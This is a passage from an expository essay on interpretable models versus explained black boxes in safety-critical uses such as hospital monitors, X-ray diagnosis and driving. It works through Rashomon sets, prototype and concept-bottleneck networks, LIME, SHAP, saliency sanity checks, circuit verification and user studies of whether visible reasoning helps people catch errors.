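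*L*(*f*) ≤ *L*(*f**) + *θ*.

The number *θ* is the largest loss of accuracy the team will accept. If the best model is wrong for 12% of patients and *θ* is one percentage point, the set contains every model that is wrong for at most 13%.

Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models*, argue that a large Rashomon set is likely to contain a simple model, and that under certain assumptions they can prove it does. A basic version of the argument goes like this:

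1. The set is large, in the sense that it contains some model *f* and every other model whose predictions differ from those of *f* by at most *δ*.
2. Every complex model, including *f*, has a simple model whose predictions differ from its own by at most *δ*.
3. Therefore the simple model closest to *f* is also in the set, and its error is within *θ* of the best.

For example, suppose a network *f* predicts the risk of deterioration, and any model whose predictions stay within 0.03 of the network's is accurate enough. A scoring system that stays that close is then accurate enough, and we don't have to build one to know that it exists.

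The second condition often fails. When the answer is a product of five inputs, no sum of functions of one or two inputs approximates it well, so the set of accurate models may be very large without containing a single EBM. A short rule list that refers to individual pixels also approximates poorly, because thousands of pixels change when a pedestrian moves slightly to the left.

The first condition depends partly on how predictable the outcome is. Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, argue that noisy outcomes tend to make the Rashomon set larger. Rearrest depends on many things that no record contains, so even the best model makes many mistakes, and a simple one may make hardly any more. A clear photograph of a stop sign leaves almost no doubt about what it shows, so a very good model can be much more accurate than a mediocre one. This difference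 may help explain why Rudin's best examples come from courts and hospitals.

For a large model, developers can rarely measure the set of models that are about as accurate. They usually infer that this set is large when very different algorithms perform about equally well, which is the sign Rudin mentions. This evidence is indirect, because five algorithms could find five good models with only bad ones in between. Even a valid proof that an accurate simple model exists does not show how to find it.

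### Prototype networks

For images, researchers have tried to make the last steps of a neural network readable and left the earlier layers as they are. The bird classifier that Rudin describes, which compares parts of a new picture with parts of training pictures, is a prototype network. Chen, Li and colleagues (2019) introduced it in *This Looks Like That*. It works in four steps:

1. Ordinary network layers turn the photograph into a grid of patches, for example 7 by 7, and describe each patch with a list of numbers.
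2. The network compares every patch with a set of stored prototypes, ten for each species. Each prototype is the list of numbers for a patch from a real training photograph, so developers can display the patch it came from.
3. For each prototype, the network finds the closest patch in the new photograph and turns the distance *d* into a similarity score, log((*d*² + 1)/(*d*² + 0.0001)).
4. It multiplies the similarities by weights and adds them up to get a total for each species.

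Suppose the patches in a photograph that best match a sparrow's head and throat are at squared distances of 0.1 and 0.2, which give similarities of 2.4 and 1.8. The closest patches to a warbler's head and throat are at squared distances of 1 and 4, which give similarities of 0.7 and 0.2. If all four weights equal 1, the sparrow scores 4.2 and the warbler 0.9, so the model classifies the bird as a sparrow. A birdwatcher can look at the matching pictures to see why.

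Chen and colleagues tested the method on photographs of 200 bird species, starting from six ordinary networks. Compared with the network it started from, each prototype version was somewhere between about 3.5 percentage points less accurate and 3 points more accurate. The best individual versions recognised about 80% of the birds.

However, an engineer can follow the addition in step 4 exactly and still misunderstand what the network is adding, because the matching pictures can mislead. They do not show whether the network judged two patches similar because of their colour, texture or shape. The numbers for a patch also depend on parts of the photograph outside it, so the network may have used more than the highlighted head. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, found that changes too small for people to see could make a patch match a prototype that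 looked nothing like it. Ordinary JPEG compression also altered the similarities.

### Concept bottleneck models

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) describes neural networks that base their predictions on concepts people already use. For a knee X-ray, the first part of the model estimates ten features that radiologists look for, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint. The second part uses only those estimates to predict how severe the arthritis is. If a doctor sees that the model has missed a bone spur, she can correct that estimate, and the model will recalculate the severity. The retina system described earlier is similar, with a map of the tissues as its intermediate step.

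The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on the X-rays. The typical error in the severity grade was 0.42 to 0.44 with the bottleneck and 0.44 for an ordinary network. On the bird photographs, where the model had to estimate 112 features such as wing colour, the bottleneck models were less accurate, misidentifying 20% to 24% of the birds compared with 17.5% for the ordinary network. The method also requires someone to label the concepts in the training pictures, and the list of concepts may leave out something important.

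A concept can also carry information that its name does not suggest. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained a model on handwritten digits with just two concepts, "this is a 4" and "this is a 5". They then used it to classify other digits as odd or even. Both concepts were false for all of those digits, so the model should have done no better than chance, but it did clearly better. The part of the model that predicted the concepts had produced probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers, and small differences between them, such as 0.02 against 0.07, gave the part that classified the digits some information about their shape.

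In a medical model, a number labelled "bone spur" could similarly carry information about the X-ray machine or the hospital. A doctor who corrected the number would then unknowingly remove that information. Developers can prevent much of this by passing on only yes-or-no answers, but that may lower accuracy.

### Mirai and AsymMirai

Two mammography models allow a direct comparison. Mirai is a neural network that uses a woman's mammograms to estimate her risk of developing breast cancer over the next five years. Donnelly, Moffett and colleagues (2024), a team that includes Rudin, built a simpler version called *AsymMirai*. It keeps Mirai's early layers but replaces the later ones with a comparison of the left and right breasts. The risk score comes from the places where the two breasts differ most, which a radiologist can look at.

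The team tested both models on 210,067 mammograms from 81,824 patients.

| Prediction | Mirai, AUC | AsymMirai, AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer within one year | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Cancer within five years | 0.71 | 0.66 |

Both differences are unlikely to be due to chance. One simple idea, asymmetry, accounts for much of Mirai's performance, but a screening programme might reasonably refuse to accept the lower AUC.

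AsymMirai did much better in 183 patients for whom it highlighted the same tissue over several years, with an AUC of 0.92 for cancer within three years. If this result holds up, the interpretable step can identify patients whose scores are more reliable. But the group was small, and the team selected it using the model's own output. AsymMirai is also only partly interpretable, since Mirai's early layers still determine what counts as a difference between the breasts.

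### Where no readable competitor exists

No interpretable model comes close to deep networks at detecting objects with a camera. A detector has to find an unknown number of pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles anywhere in the picture, at any size and often partly hidden. Before deep learning, engineers designed the visual features themselves and used explicit models of how the parts of an object fit together. On a standard test from 2010, the best-known detector of that kind had a mean average precision of 33.4%, a score that reflects both missed objects and false detections. Girshick, Donahue and colleagues reached 53.7% with a neural network in *Rich Feature Hierarchies for Accurate Object Detection and Semantic Segmentation* (2014), and networks have improved greatly since.

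Developers can attach prototypes or concepts to a detector, but a deep network still has to compute them. *Inspect, Understand, Overcome* (Houben, Abrecht and colleagues, 2021), a survey by researchers from German carmakers, their suppliers and research institutes, has a chapter on interpretability that covers visual analysis, intermediate representations, maps of influential pixels and simpler stand-in models. Most of these are ways to examine a deep network rather than replace it.

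The vehicle may still be able to depend less on the detector, although this would not make the detector readable. Salay and Czarnecki suggest that radar and an ordinary program may be enough if the vehicle only needs to know whether something solid is within 10 metres. Engineers can also write readable rules for what the vehicle does once the network has reported a pedestrian.

Other sensor data fall in between. A few temperatures and pressures form a table, so a readable model has a good chance of matching a network's accuracy. A laser scan of a street is more like a photograph. Engineers can often reduce a recording of a machine's vibrations to a few meaningful numbers, such as the strength of the vibration at the speed at which a bearing turns, and give those to a readable model. This works only if the numbers preserve the signs of danger. Engineers may also use a network on a few readings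 for reasons other than accuracy. For example, researchers trained the ACAS Xu networks for avoiding aircraft collisions to replace a table of advice that took up too much memory.

### What "equally accurate" must mean for safety

Nearly all these comparisons use averages, in which a harmless mistake can count as much as a fatal one. Suppose engineers test two pedestrian detectors on 10,000 pedestrians, of whom 500 are in the car's path.

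| | Pedestrians | Missed by detector A | Missed by detector B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not in the car's path | 9,500 | 195 | 160 |
| In the car's path | 500 | 5 | 40 |
| Total | 10,000 | 200 | 200 |

Detectors A and B both find 98% of pedestrians, but A misses 1% of the people the car could hit and B misses 8%. Either could be the interpretable model. Rudin proposes banning black boxes where an interpretable model performs equally well. If the law measured performance by the share of all pedestrians found, A and B would count as equal. The ban could then force a manufacturer to use B, the more dangerous detector, if B were the interpretable one.

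The averages also stop being equal when conditions change. Suppose the manufacturer starts selling the car in a city where people cross between moving vehicles, so that 2,000 of every 10,000 pedestrians are in its path. If the miss rates within each group stay the same, A misses about 184 of the 10,000 and B misses about 295.

Those rates may also change in practice. Houben and colleagues point out that new weather or a different camera can make a network perform worse, and that networks often give confident answers about things that were not in their training data. Distribution shift also causes problems for interpretable models. Billa and colleagues left a quarter of the range of outcomes, such as the highest values, out of training and tested their models on that quarter. EBM stayed near the top of the rankings, but decision trees fell. The study included no black-box models, so it does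 not show whether EBM would handle the shift better than one.

AUC does not solve the problem, because it combines the results for every possible cut-off, including ones no hospital would use. Two monitors can have the same AUC even though one raises far more false alerts when the hospital sets both to catch 95% of deteriorating patients.

Comparing models on dangerous cases also takes a lot of data, because such cases are usually rare. If a monitor catches 80 of 100 deteriorating patients, its true sensitivity could plausibly be between 71% and 87%. A rule list that catches 76 might be as good or considerably worse. Finding no clear difference in such a small test doesn't show that the models are equal. Before the test, the team should decide which cases count as dangerous and how many extra misses it would accept, then collect enough dangerous cases to rule out a larger difference.

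## What an explanation of a neural network can prove

If no readable model does well enough on the dangerous cases, developers may choose a neural network and explain its behaviour afterwards. LIME, saliency maps and SHAP are three widely used methods for explaining single decisions. The hospital's two-neuron network is small enough to show how these methods work. It gives a score of 1.08, too low for an alert, to a 90-year-old with an oxygen saturation of 89% who breathes only six times a minute.

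### How the methods work

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which imitates a complicated model in the neighbourhood of one input. For the 90-year-old, it would work like this:

1. LIME invents many patients by randomly changing the real patient's readings.
2. It runs the network on each invented patient and records the score.
3. It gives each invented patient a weight, which is smaller the more that patient differs from the real one.
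4. It fits a simple formula to the scores, usually a weighted sum of a few inputs.

The formula *g* is the one that minimises

Σ *π*(*z*) × (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*))²,

where *f* is the network, *z* runs over the invented patients, and *π*(*z*) is the weight.

Near the 90-year-old, only the first neuron is active. LIME would show that the score rises by about 0.36 for each percentage point of lost saturation and by about 0.09 for each extra breath, but falls by about 0.18 for each decade of age. A doctor who saw the age figure would know something was wrong. Among similar patients who breathe 30 times a minute, the second neuron is also active, and the score falls by only 0.04 per decade. If LIME gives those patients much weight, it blends the two effects, so the explanation depends partly on how wide a neighbourhood the developers choose.

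A saliency map does something similar for an image. The basic version calculates the gradient, which is how much the network's score would change if each pixel changed slightly, and shows the most influential pixels as the brightest. Among the many variants, guided backpropagation discards negative values as it works backwards through the layers, Grad-CAM measures influence at a late layer instead of at the pixels, and integrated gradients adds up the gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one.

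SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, divides a score among the inputs. It starts from the score the model would give without knowing anything about the patient, reveals the inputs one at a time, and credits each input with the change it causes. The order can matter, so SHAP averages over every possible order. For input *i* out of *M* inputs, the result is

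*φ*ᵢ = Σ [|*S*|! (*M* − |*S*| − 1)! / *M*!] × [*v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*)].

The sum runs over every set *S* of the other inputs, |*S*| is the number of inputs in the set, and *v*(*S*) is the model's score given only the inputs in *S*. SHAP usually estimates *v*(*S*) by averaging over many past patients. This example instead uses one reference patient to keep the arithmetic short. The reference patient is 40 years old, has a saturation of 96%, and also breathes six times a minute, so only saturation and age differ between the two patients.

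| | Age 40 | Age 90 |
|---|---|---|
| Saturation 96% | 0 | 0 |
| Saturation 89% | 1.98 | 1.08 |

If saturation changes first, it raises the score from 0 to 1.98, and age then lowers it by 0.90. If age changes first, it does nothing, and saturation then raises the score by 1.08. With two inputs, each order counts for half:

- saturation: (1.98 + 1.08) / 2 = 1.53
- age: (−0.90 + 0) / 2 = −0.45

The two values add up to 1.08, exactly the difference between the patient's score and the reference score. The explanation also exposes the fault, because it shows that age counted against the alert.

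Now suppose the monitor is on a geriatric ward and the reference patient is also 90. Age no longer differs, so it gets a value of zero, saturation gets all 1.08, and the explanation no longer shows the fault. Lundberg and Lee proved that only SHAP divides up a score in a way that meets certain reasonable conditions. But *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that the proof takes *v* as given, and that the choice of *v* can change the result considerably.

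### Rudin's dilemma

Rudin objects that such an explanation could replace the network if it were perfect. Otherwise, it is wrong in cases the user cannot identify, which undermines trust in both the explanation and the network.

The idea that a perfect explanation could replace the network applies only to global explanations. LIME's three figures for the 90-year-old can be exactly right for very similar patients, but the hospital would still need the network to score everyone else. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that an explanation usually cannot be completely faithful unless it is a full description of the model, and they aim only for fidelity near one input.

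Users can also sometimes tell where an explanation is wrong. Suppose a short decision tree agrees with the network for 90% of patients. The hospital can run both on every new patient and withhold the tree's explanation whenever the answers differ. But this check cannot detect cases where the tree reaches the same answer for a different reason, as with the imitation of COMPAS that used race. Rudin suggests calling such imitations "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations, which would at least avoid implying that they give the original model's reasons.

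Developers can also measure the error. If the tree disagrees with the network for 200 of 2,000 randomly chosen patients, the true rate of disagreement on that ward is probably between 8.7% and 11.3%. This measurement is valid, but it is an average over all patients. The tree might raise an alert for every patient whose saturation is below 90%. If very old patients who breathe slowly make up 2% of the ward, the network could raise no alerts for any of them, whatever their saturation, and still agree with the tree for 90% of patients.

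The team could measure the disagreement among those patients separately, but it would have to run the network on them, and could then check directly whether the network raises the alerts. Measuring the error therefore gives the team a reply to Rudin's claim that an imperfect explanation is worthless, but it also makes the explanation less important as evidence. The team would mainly use the explanation to help choose which patients to test.

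A guarantee would be more useful if it limited the error for every possible input, but some guarantees cover only the trade-off between accuracy and readability. In *Locally Pareto-Optimal Interpretations for Black-Box Machine Learning Models*, Joshi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) build decision trees that imitate a black box. They use a fast search to find promising trees, then a logic solver to check that no tree scores slightly better on either accuracy or readability without scoring worse on the other. The best tree with ten branches might still disagree with the network for a fifth of patients.

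### Explanations that failed simple tests

Researchers found early on that some explanations hardly depended on the model. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer, until nothing the classifiers had learned was left. A saliency map that explains what a network has learned should then change completely. Basic gradient maps and Grad-CAM changed, but guided backpropagation produced almost the same picture throughout.

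In a second test, they shuffled the labels in the training data and trained new networks to memorise the wrong answers. The guided backpropagation maps still highlighted plausible parts of the image and looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines shapes without any training. In the integrated gradients maps, the positive and negative values no longer matched the original ones after randomisation, but the outline of the bird in the photograph was still visible, so a person could easily have accepted the map.

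*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that, for every method it tested that leaves the gradients unmodified, the maps change when the network's weights change. Passing this check does not show that a map is accurate, since a map can depend on the network and still misrepresent it.

A developer can also manipulate an explanation. LIME and SHAP both run the model on artificial inputs, and *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2019) exploited this by building a model that made biased predictions about real people but answered the artificial inputs in a way that made the explanations look harmless. The method worked on criminal justice and credit data, and it fooled LIME more easily than SHAP. *SHLIME* (Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues, 2025) reproduced the result and found that some combinations of LIME and SHAP were much better at detecting the hidden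 bias. An assessor who relies on a manufacturer's explanations therefore needs access to the model as well. An honest developer's explanations can also be distorted, though less severely, because a network may behave oddly on combinations of readings that no real patient has.

Even a correctly calculated explanation may not answer the user's question. Suppose a monitor uses only breathing rate. At 20 breaths a minute it gives a score of 0.6, and its average score is 0.4. SHAP must give breathing rate a value of +0.2, because its values add up to the difference between the score and the average. A nurse might conclude that the score would be higher at 21 breaths, but SHAP would give the same +0.2 even if the score fell between 20 and 21.

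Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, turned this into a general proof. It covers SHAP, integrated gradients and any other method with two properties: the values add up to the difference from the baseline, and an input whose effect is separate from the others gets the value it would get on its own. One of their examples is a hospital that wants to know whether a network uses a watermark on an X-ray. The hospital looks at the explanation and applies some rule for deciding. Across all the networks a flexible design allows, the theorem says that

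specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Here sensitivity is the rule's lowest chance of flagging a network that uses the watermark, and specificity is its lowest chance of clearing a network that does not. A coin toss achieves 0.5 for both, and no rule based on the explanation alone can guarantee a better combination.

The theorem concerns the worst case, so Bilodeau and colleagues also trained ordinary networks on eight standard datasets. They tested whether explanations could be used to predict if raising an input would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to the input at all. SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than guessing. Gradients and LIME sometimes did better on simple tabular data, but on images every method was close to guessing.

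A more direct way to answer such questions is to change the input and run the network again. To find out whether a network uses a watermark, a hospital can erase it from the X-ray and see whether the score changes. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then running the model many times. Such experiments often give a safety engineer better evidence than an explanation of the network does.

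### Rebuilding a model from its explanation

SHAP did much better in a test by Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*. They reason that if an explanation really describes how a model uses its inputs, it should be possible to rebuild the model's predictions from it. For SHAP, they did this as follows:

1. Calculate SHAP values for a sample of the training cases.
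2. For each input, plot the SHAP values against the input's own values, and average them in up to 20 groups to get a curve.
3. For a new case, read one number off each curve and add the numbers to a constant.
4. Compare the total with the black box's actual prediction.

They rebuilt predictions from LIME in a similar way. They also tested partial dependence plots, which show the average prediction as one input varies, and accumulated local effects (ALE), which add up the effects of small changes to an input. The black boxes were random forests, boosted trees, neural networks and support vector machines, trained on 13 real datasets with 20 splits between training and test data.

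In the table, fidelity is the share of the variation in the black box's predictions that the rebuilt model reproduces. A negative figure means the rebuilt model did worse than always predicting the average. As a check, Selbæk and Hammer shuffled the values along each curve, which should destroy the explanation. The last column shows how well the rebuilt models predicted the real outcomes in the datasets where those outcomes were yes or no.

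| Explanation | Fidelity | Fidelity after shuffling | AUC for real outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.798 | −0.416 | 0.895 |
| ALE | 0.713 | −0.741 | 0.870 |
| Partial dependence | 0.702 | −0.654 | 0.890 |
| LIME | 0.540 | −0.218 | 0.845 |

LIME's fidelity is low partly because its fitting method makes effects look too small. It rose to 0.762 when Selbæk and Hammer allowed each curve to be stretched. The ranking also depends on the data. They proved that if the inputs are independent, adding up partial dependence curves gives the best additive summary of a model. SHAP was slightly worse than partial dependence on artificial data with independent inputs, and led only on the real datasets, where inputs are correlated.

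These results do not contradict the impossibility theorem. A single SHAP value of +0.2 does not show whether the score rises or falls as the input increases, but a curve through the SHAP values of many patients can. Developers who want to know how a network generally uses an input should therefore look at many explanations.

Selbæk and Hammer also tested the measures that researchers use to compare explanations. They damaged explanations by adding noise or shuffling the curves, then checked how often each measure ranked the intact version higher. Guessing would be right half the time. Their own measure was right in 97% of comparisons, and a measure of explanation stability was right in 96%. Faithfulness correlation, which checks whether the model responds to changed inputs as the explanation predicts, was right in 98%.

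Three other common measures failed. Infidelity, which also compares predicted and actual responses to changes, handled noise fairly well but ranked the intact explanation above the shuffled one in only 35% of comparisons. Sparseness and complexity, which reward explanations that concentrate on a few inputs, ranked the intact explanation higher only about a third of the time. A team that chooses the explanation with the best sparseness score may well choose a worse explanation.

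Selbæk and Hammer think their results count somewhat against Rudin's view. The black boxes had an average AUC of 0.917, versus 0.900 for a readable model that adds up one curve per input. The model rebuilt from SHAP reached 0.895, so the explanation conveyed nearly as much about the task as the readable model did. On this view, a hospital that uses a black box with SHAP keeps the extra accuracy and loses little insight. They add that the comparison does not settle the debate, which also involves issues such as auditing and people's ability to contest decisions.

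The same figures can support Rudin. Selbæk and Hammer attribute the black box's advantage of 0.017 to interactions between inputs, which an additive explanation cannot convey, so the explanation leaves out the source of the extra accuracy. A doctor can see everything the readable model does, but would miss about a fifth of the variation in the black box's predictions by relying on its SHAP curves. A better readable model might also have narrowed the gap, because this one lacked the curves for pairs of inputs that explainable boosting machines have.

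The figures are also all averages. Selbæk and Hammer left out another dataset because partial dependence failed so badly for one model that it dominated the results. They report the omission, and it is reasonable when comparing methods in general, but a safety engineer would particularly want to know about such a failure.

### Tracing the computation inside a network

The methods discussed so far describe how a network's output responds to its inputs. Mechanistic interpretability examines the calculations in between. Researchers look for features, which are patterns of activity that represent something recognisable, and circuits, which are the parts of the network that combine features to produce a certain behaviour. They then test a proposed circuit by changing or switching off parts of the network.

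Altering a network's internal activity can show whether the network uses the information it contains. For example, a researcher might find that the activity inside an X-ray network reveals which hospital took the image. To show that the network uses this information in its diagnosis, the researcher would have to alter that activity and see whether the diagnosis changes.

Features are difficult to identify because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A common remedy is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to describe the first network's activity as a combination of a few features from a long list. By 2024, researchers were applying sparse autoencoders to models with billions of weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists several ways sparse autoencoders fail. For example, the features can change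 when researchers retrain the autoencoder from a different random starting point, so an engineer who found no dangerous feature after one training run might find one after another.

Barez and colleagues argue that looking inside a network can add to tests of its behaviour, but they say it is unclear whether current methods can deal with the failures those tests miss. They list false confidence from an incomplete or incorrect explanation as one risk.

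Accounts of circuits have similar problems. Researchers usually check a circuit by fixing the rest of the network at constant values and comparing the circuit's output with the full network's on a sample of inputs. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) found in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* that extremely small changes to those inputs could make the two outputs disagree. A circuit can also look as small as possible when it is not, because removing any one part may stop it working while removing two parts together leaves a smaller circuit that works.

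Hadad and colleagues use software for formal verification to find circuits with guarantees. The software connects a copy of the circuit to the full network so that both receive the same input. It then tries to prove that

‖*f*_C(*z*) − *f*(*z*)‖ ≤ *δ* for every input *z* in the chosen region,

where *f*_C is the circuit, *f* is the full network and *δ* is the largest difference the team will accept. The algorithm starts with the whole network and removes one part at a time, as long as the proof still succeeds.

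The hospital's network has a circuit of this kind. For patients aged up to 100 who breathe at most ten times a minute, the second neuron's sum is at most 0.3 × 10 + 0.2 × 10 − 5 = 0, so the neuron is always off. The first neuron alone therefore gives exactly the network's answer for all these patients. An engineer can conclude from its weights that greater age never raises the score in this group, which is much more than SHAP showed about one 90-year-old.

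Hadad and colleagues proved their guarantees for small regions around particular images, using networks that are common in verification research. Such networks are generally much smaller than those that process a car's camera images. Still, Hadad and colleagues showed that it is possible to prove a limit on an explanation's error over infinitely many inputs. In 2022, Wei and colleagues could not find any explanation method with such a limit.

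### The X-ray network and the word "portable"

In a well-known example, an explanation exposed a fault in networks that detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 images from three American hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai but only 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health. A network trained on images from both had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the same two sources, but only 0.815 on images from Indiana.

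Much of the network's apparent skill could have come from recognising the hospital. Ranking the images from the first two hospitals by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861, and a network trained to identify the hospital was correct for more than 99.9% of the images from each. To test this, Zech and colleagues trained networks on samples with different rates of pneumonia.

| Pneumonia rate in the training images | AUC at the same hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
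|---|---|---|
| 5% at both | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9.9% at Mount Sinai, 0.1% at the other | 0.899 | 0.641 |

Testing and a controlled experiment showed that the more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the network did on X-rays from hospitals in its training data and the worse it did on X-rays from other hospitals. Heatmaps added a clue about how a network recognised the hospital. They highlighted the metal markers that technicians place in the corner of an X-ray to show left and right.

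The evidence about the word "portable" comes from Zech's blog post *What are radiological deep learning models actually learning?* Technicians use portable scanners for patients too ill to leave their beds, and these images often carry the label PORTABLE. Some heatmaps showed the label raising the predicted probability of pneumonia or an enlarged heart. In one case, the area of lung with signs of pneumonia lowered it. The dataset did not record which scans were portable, so Zech could not fully check the pattern. The heatmaps therefore suggest, but do not prove, that the network relied on the label.

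Another study ran the missing kind of experiment on networks that detect COVID-19. Researchers swapped the written text between X-rays of patients with and without the disease. According to Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays*, this showed that the networks' performance depended on the text.

The portable label also shows how explanations can reveal faults that tests miss. Other hospitals use portable scanners for very ill patients, so a network that relied on the label might do well in tests there too. Zech and colleagues describe a similar danger with collapsed lungs, which doctors treat by inserting a tube into the chest. A network could learn to recognise the tube and then miss patients who had not yet been treated. If the test images also came mostly from treated patients, the results would look good, but a heatmap centred on the tube could reveal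 the fault.

### Why finding no fault proves less

A single suspicious explanation can reveal a serious fault, particularly if an experiment confirms it. In a demonstration by Ribeiro and colleagues, a text classifier distinguished messages about atheism from messages about Christianity with 94% accuracy. LIME showed that it relied on words from the message headers, such as "Posting". That word was in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism. The explanation was enough to show that the classifier would fail on ordinary text.

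Finding nothing suspicious is much weaker evidence, because even if the network has a fault, the team may have looked at the wrong cases, used a method that cannot show the fault, or failed to recognise it. If a fault affects one patient in 1,000 and the team examines explanations for 200 random patients, there is an 82% chance that it affects none of them. Experiments with users test whether people notice the faults that an explanation does show.

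Testing has part of the same weakness, since a network can pass every test and still fail later. But a random test shows directly whether the network gave the right answer, so engineers can use the results to estimate an upper limit on the failure rate. They can't get such a limit from explanations unless they know how often the explanation method reveals existing faults.

Developers could estimate this by deliberately building faults into networks and counting how many the method exposes. Suppose engineers think there is a 20% chance that a network relies on irrelevant labels, and their method has exposed 60% of such faults in trials without raising false alarms. If it finds nothing, the chance of a fault falls to

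(0.2 × 0.4) / (0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8) ≈ 9%.

Finding no fault is therefore some evidence of safety, though far from proof. If the method exposed none of the planted faults, the chance would stay at 20%. The calculation assumes that natural faults are as easy to find as planted ones, but they may be harder to find.

An explanation with a formal guarantee can go further and rule out a particular fault. For example, it can prove that the hospital's network raises an alert for every patient aged up to 100 with a saturation of 85% or less, including patients whom no test or explanation has covered. For these patients, the first neuron's sum is at least 0.4 × 15 − 0.2 × 10 − 2 = 2, which adds at least 1.8 to the total. The second neuron can never subtract anything, so the total is always above 1.5, which triggers an alert.

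For a large network, software would have to do this calculation, which would formally verify the network whether or not anyone understood how it worked. The explanation could still help engineers decide what to prove. It could also give them a smaller circuit to analyse, as long as they allowed for the proven difference *δ* between the circuit and the network.

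## Whether people catch more errors when they can see the reasoning

A readable model or an explanation can help catch a fault only if someone notices the fault. Supporters of both approaches assume that a person who can see a model's reasoning will catch more of its errors than a person who sees only its output. Rudin expects people to question a rule they can read, and developers who explain their networks expect a doctor to distrust a diagnosis if the heatmap highlights the wrong part of an X-ray. Hackstadt, in *Beyond Explainability*, an essay for a university ethics centre, claims that interpretability "will readily expose bias or shortcut learning".

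For visible reasoning to help a person catch a model's errors, she has to look at the right part of the display, recognise the mistake, and overrule the model. She also has to accept the model's output when it is right.

### Users, developers and assessors

How likely someone is to catch an error depends on their job. A nurse using the hospital monitor has one patient and perhaps a few seconds to decide whether to believe its output. A developer can study thousands of past patients, rerun the network with changed readings, and retrain it. An assessor may have weeks, but spends them judging whether the developers' evidence supports their safety case.

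Suppose only one person in ten would notice a certain fault when shown the model's reasoning. A nurse using the model would probably miss it. But if 20 developers reviewed the model independently, there would be an 88% chance that at least one of them noticed, and the team could then correct the model for every future patient. Real colleagues share blind spots, so the true figure would be lower. Even so, displaying the reasoning could be well worth it during development, even if it hardly helps users.

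### A readable model of apartment prices

The most careful test of a readable model is *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), by Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues. They asked 3,800 members of the public to estimate the prices of New York apartments, in most cases with help from a simple model that adds up weighted inputs. Some participants could see the weights, such as $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. Others saw the same predictions from what looked like a black box.

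The model does not account for the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms, so its price for a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms is far too high. Anyone who could see the weights could calculate that the second and third bathrooms had added $700,000. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues measured how far participants moved away from the model's price for such an apartment. The last column of the table shows how much less participants corrected the price when they could see the weights, in standard deviations calculated from the published test statistics.

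| Experiment | Participants | Reduction in correction |
|---|---|---|
| 1. New York prices | 1,250 | 0.19 |
| 2. Prices divided by ten | 750 | 0.34 |
| 3. Participants made their own estimate first | 1,000 | about 0 |
| 4. No warning | 397 | 0.37 |
| 4. Warning about the unusual layout | 403 | about 0 |

In three of the five comparisons, people who could see how the model worked were worse at correcting its mistake. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the numbers on the screen distracted them from the odd layout. The disadvantage seems to have disappeared when people made their own estimate first or read a warning, but seeing the weights didn't help them in either case.

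Participants who saw the weights of a two-input model were better at predicting its prices, so they understood it, but they didn't use that understanding to catch the error. For ordinary apartments, participants in every group would have done better on average by copying the model's price than by adjusting it.

The experiment also bears on Rudin's claim that people struggle to combine a black box's output with outside information. The two-input model did not use the number of bedrooms, but participants could see it. Those who knew the model's weights had the information that Rudin says a judge needs to adjust a black box's output and lacks, yet they adjusted less. However, the participants were lay people earning a flat fee, and the result comes from one model for one task. A judge or an engineer might do better.

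### Clinicians shown a biased model

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues published a similar test of explanations in JAMA in 2023, with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The participants read nine descriptions of patients with respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. For six of the patients, they also saw a model's predictions. The researchers randomly assigned 226 participants to see heatmaps with the predictions and 231 to see the predictions alone.

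Some of the models were deliberately biased. One gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that this model's heatmaps highlighted signs of age outside the lungs, such as low bone density. The table shows the results that The Hospitalist reported, as percentage-point changes from the 73% accuracy that participants achieved without a model.

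| | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heatmaps recovered only about a fifth of the accuracy that clinicians lost to the biased models, and the difference was not significant. Jabbour had expected participants to notice the fault because the heatmaps made it obvious. More accurate explanations would therefore not have solved the problem, but training might have. Healthcare Dive reported that about two-thirds of the participants did not know that a model could be systematically biased.

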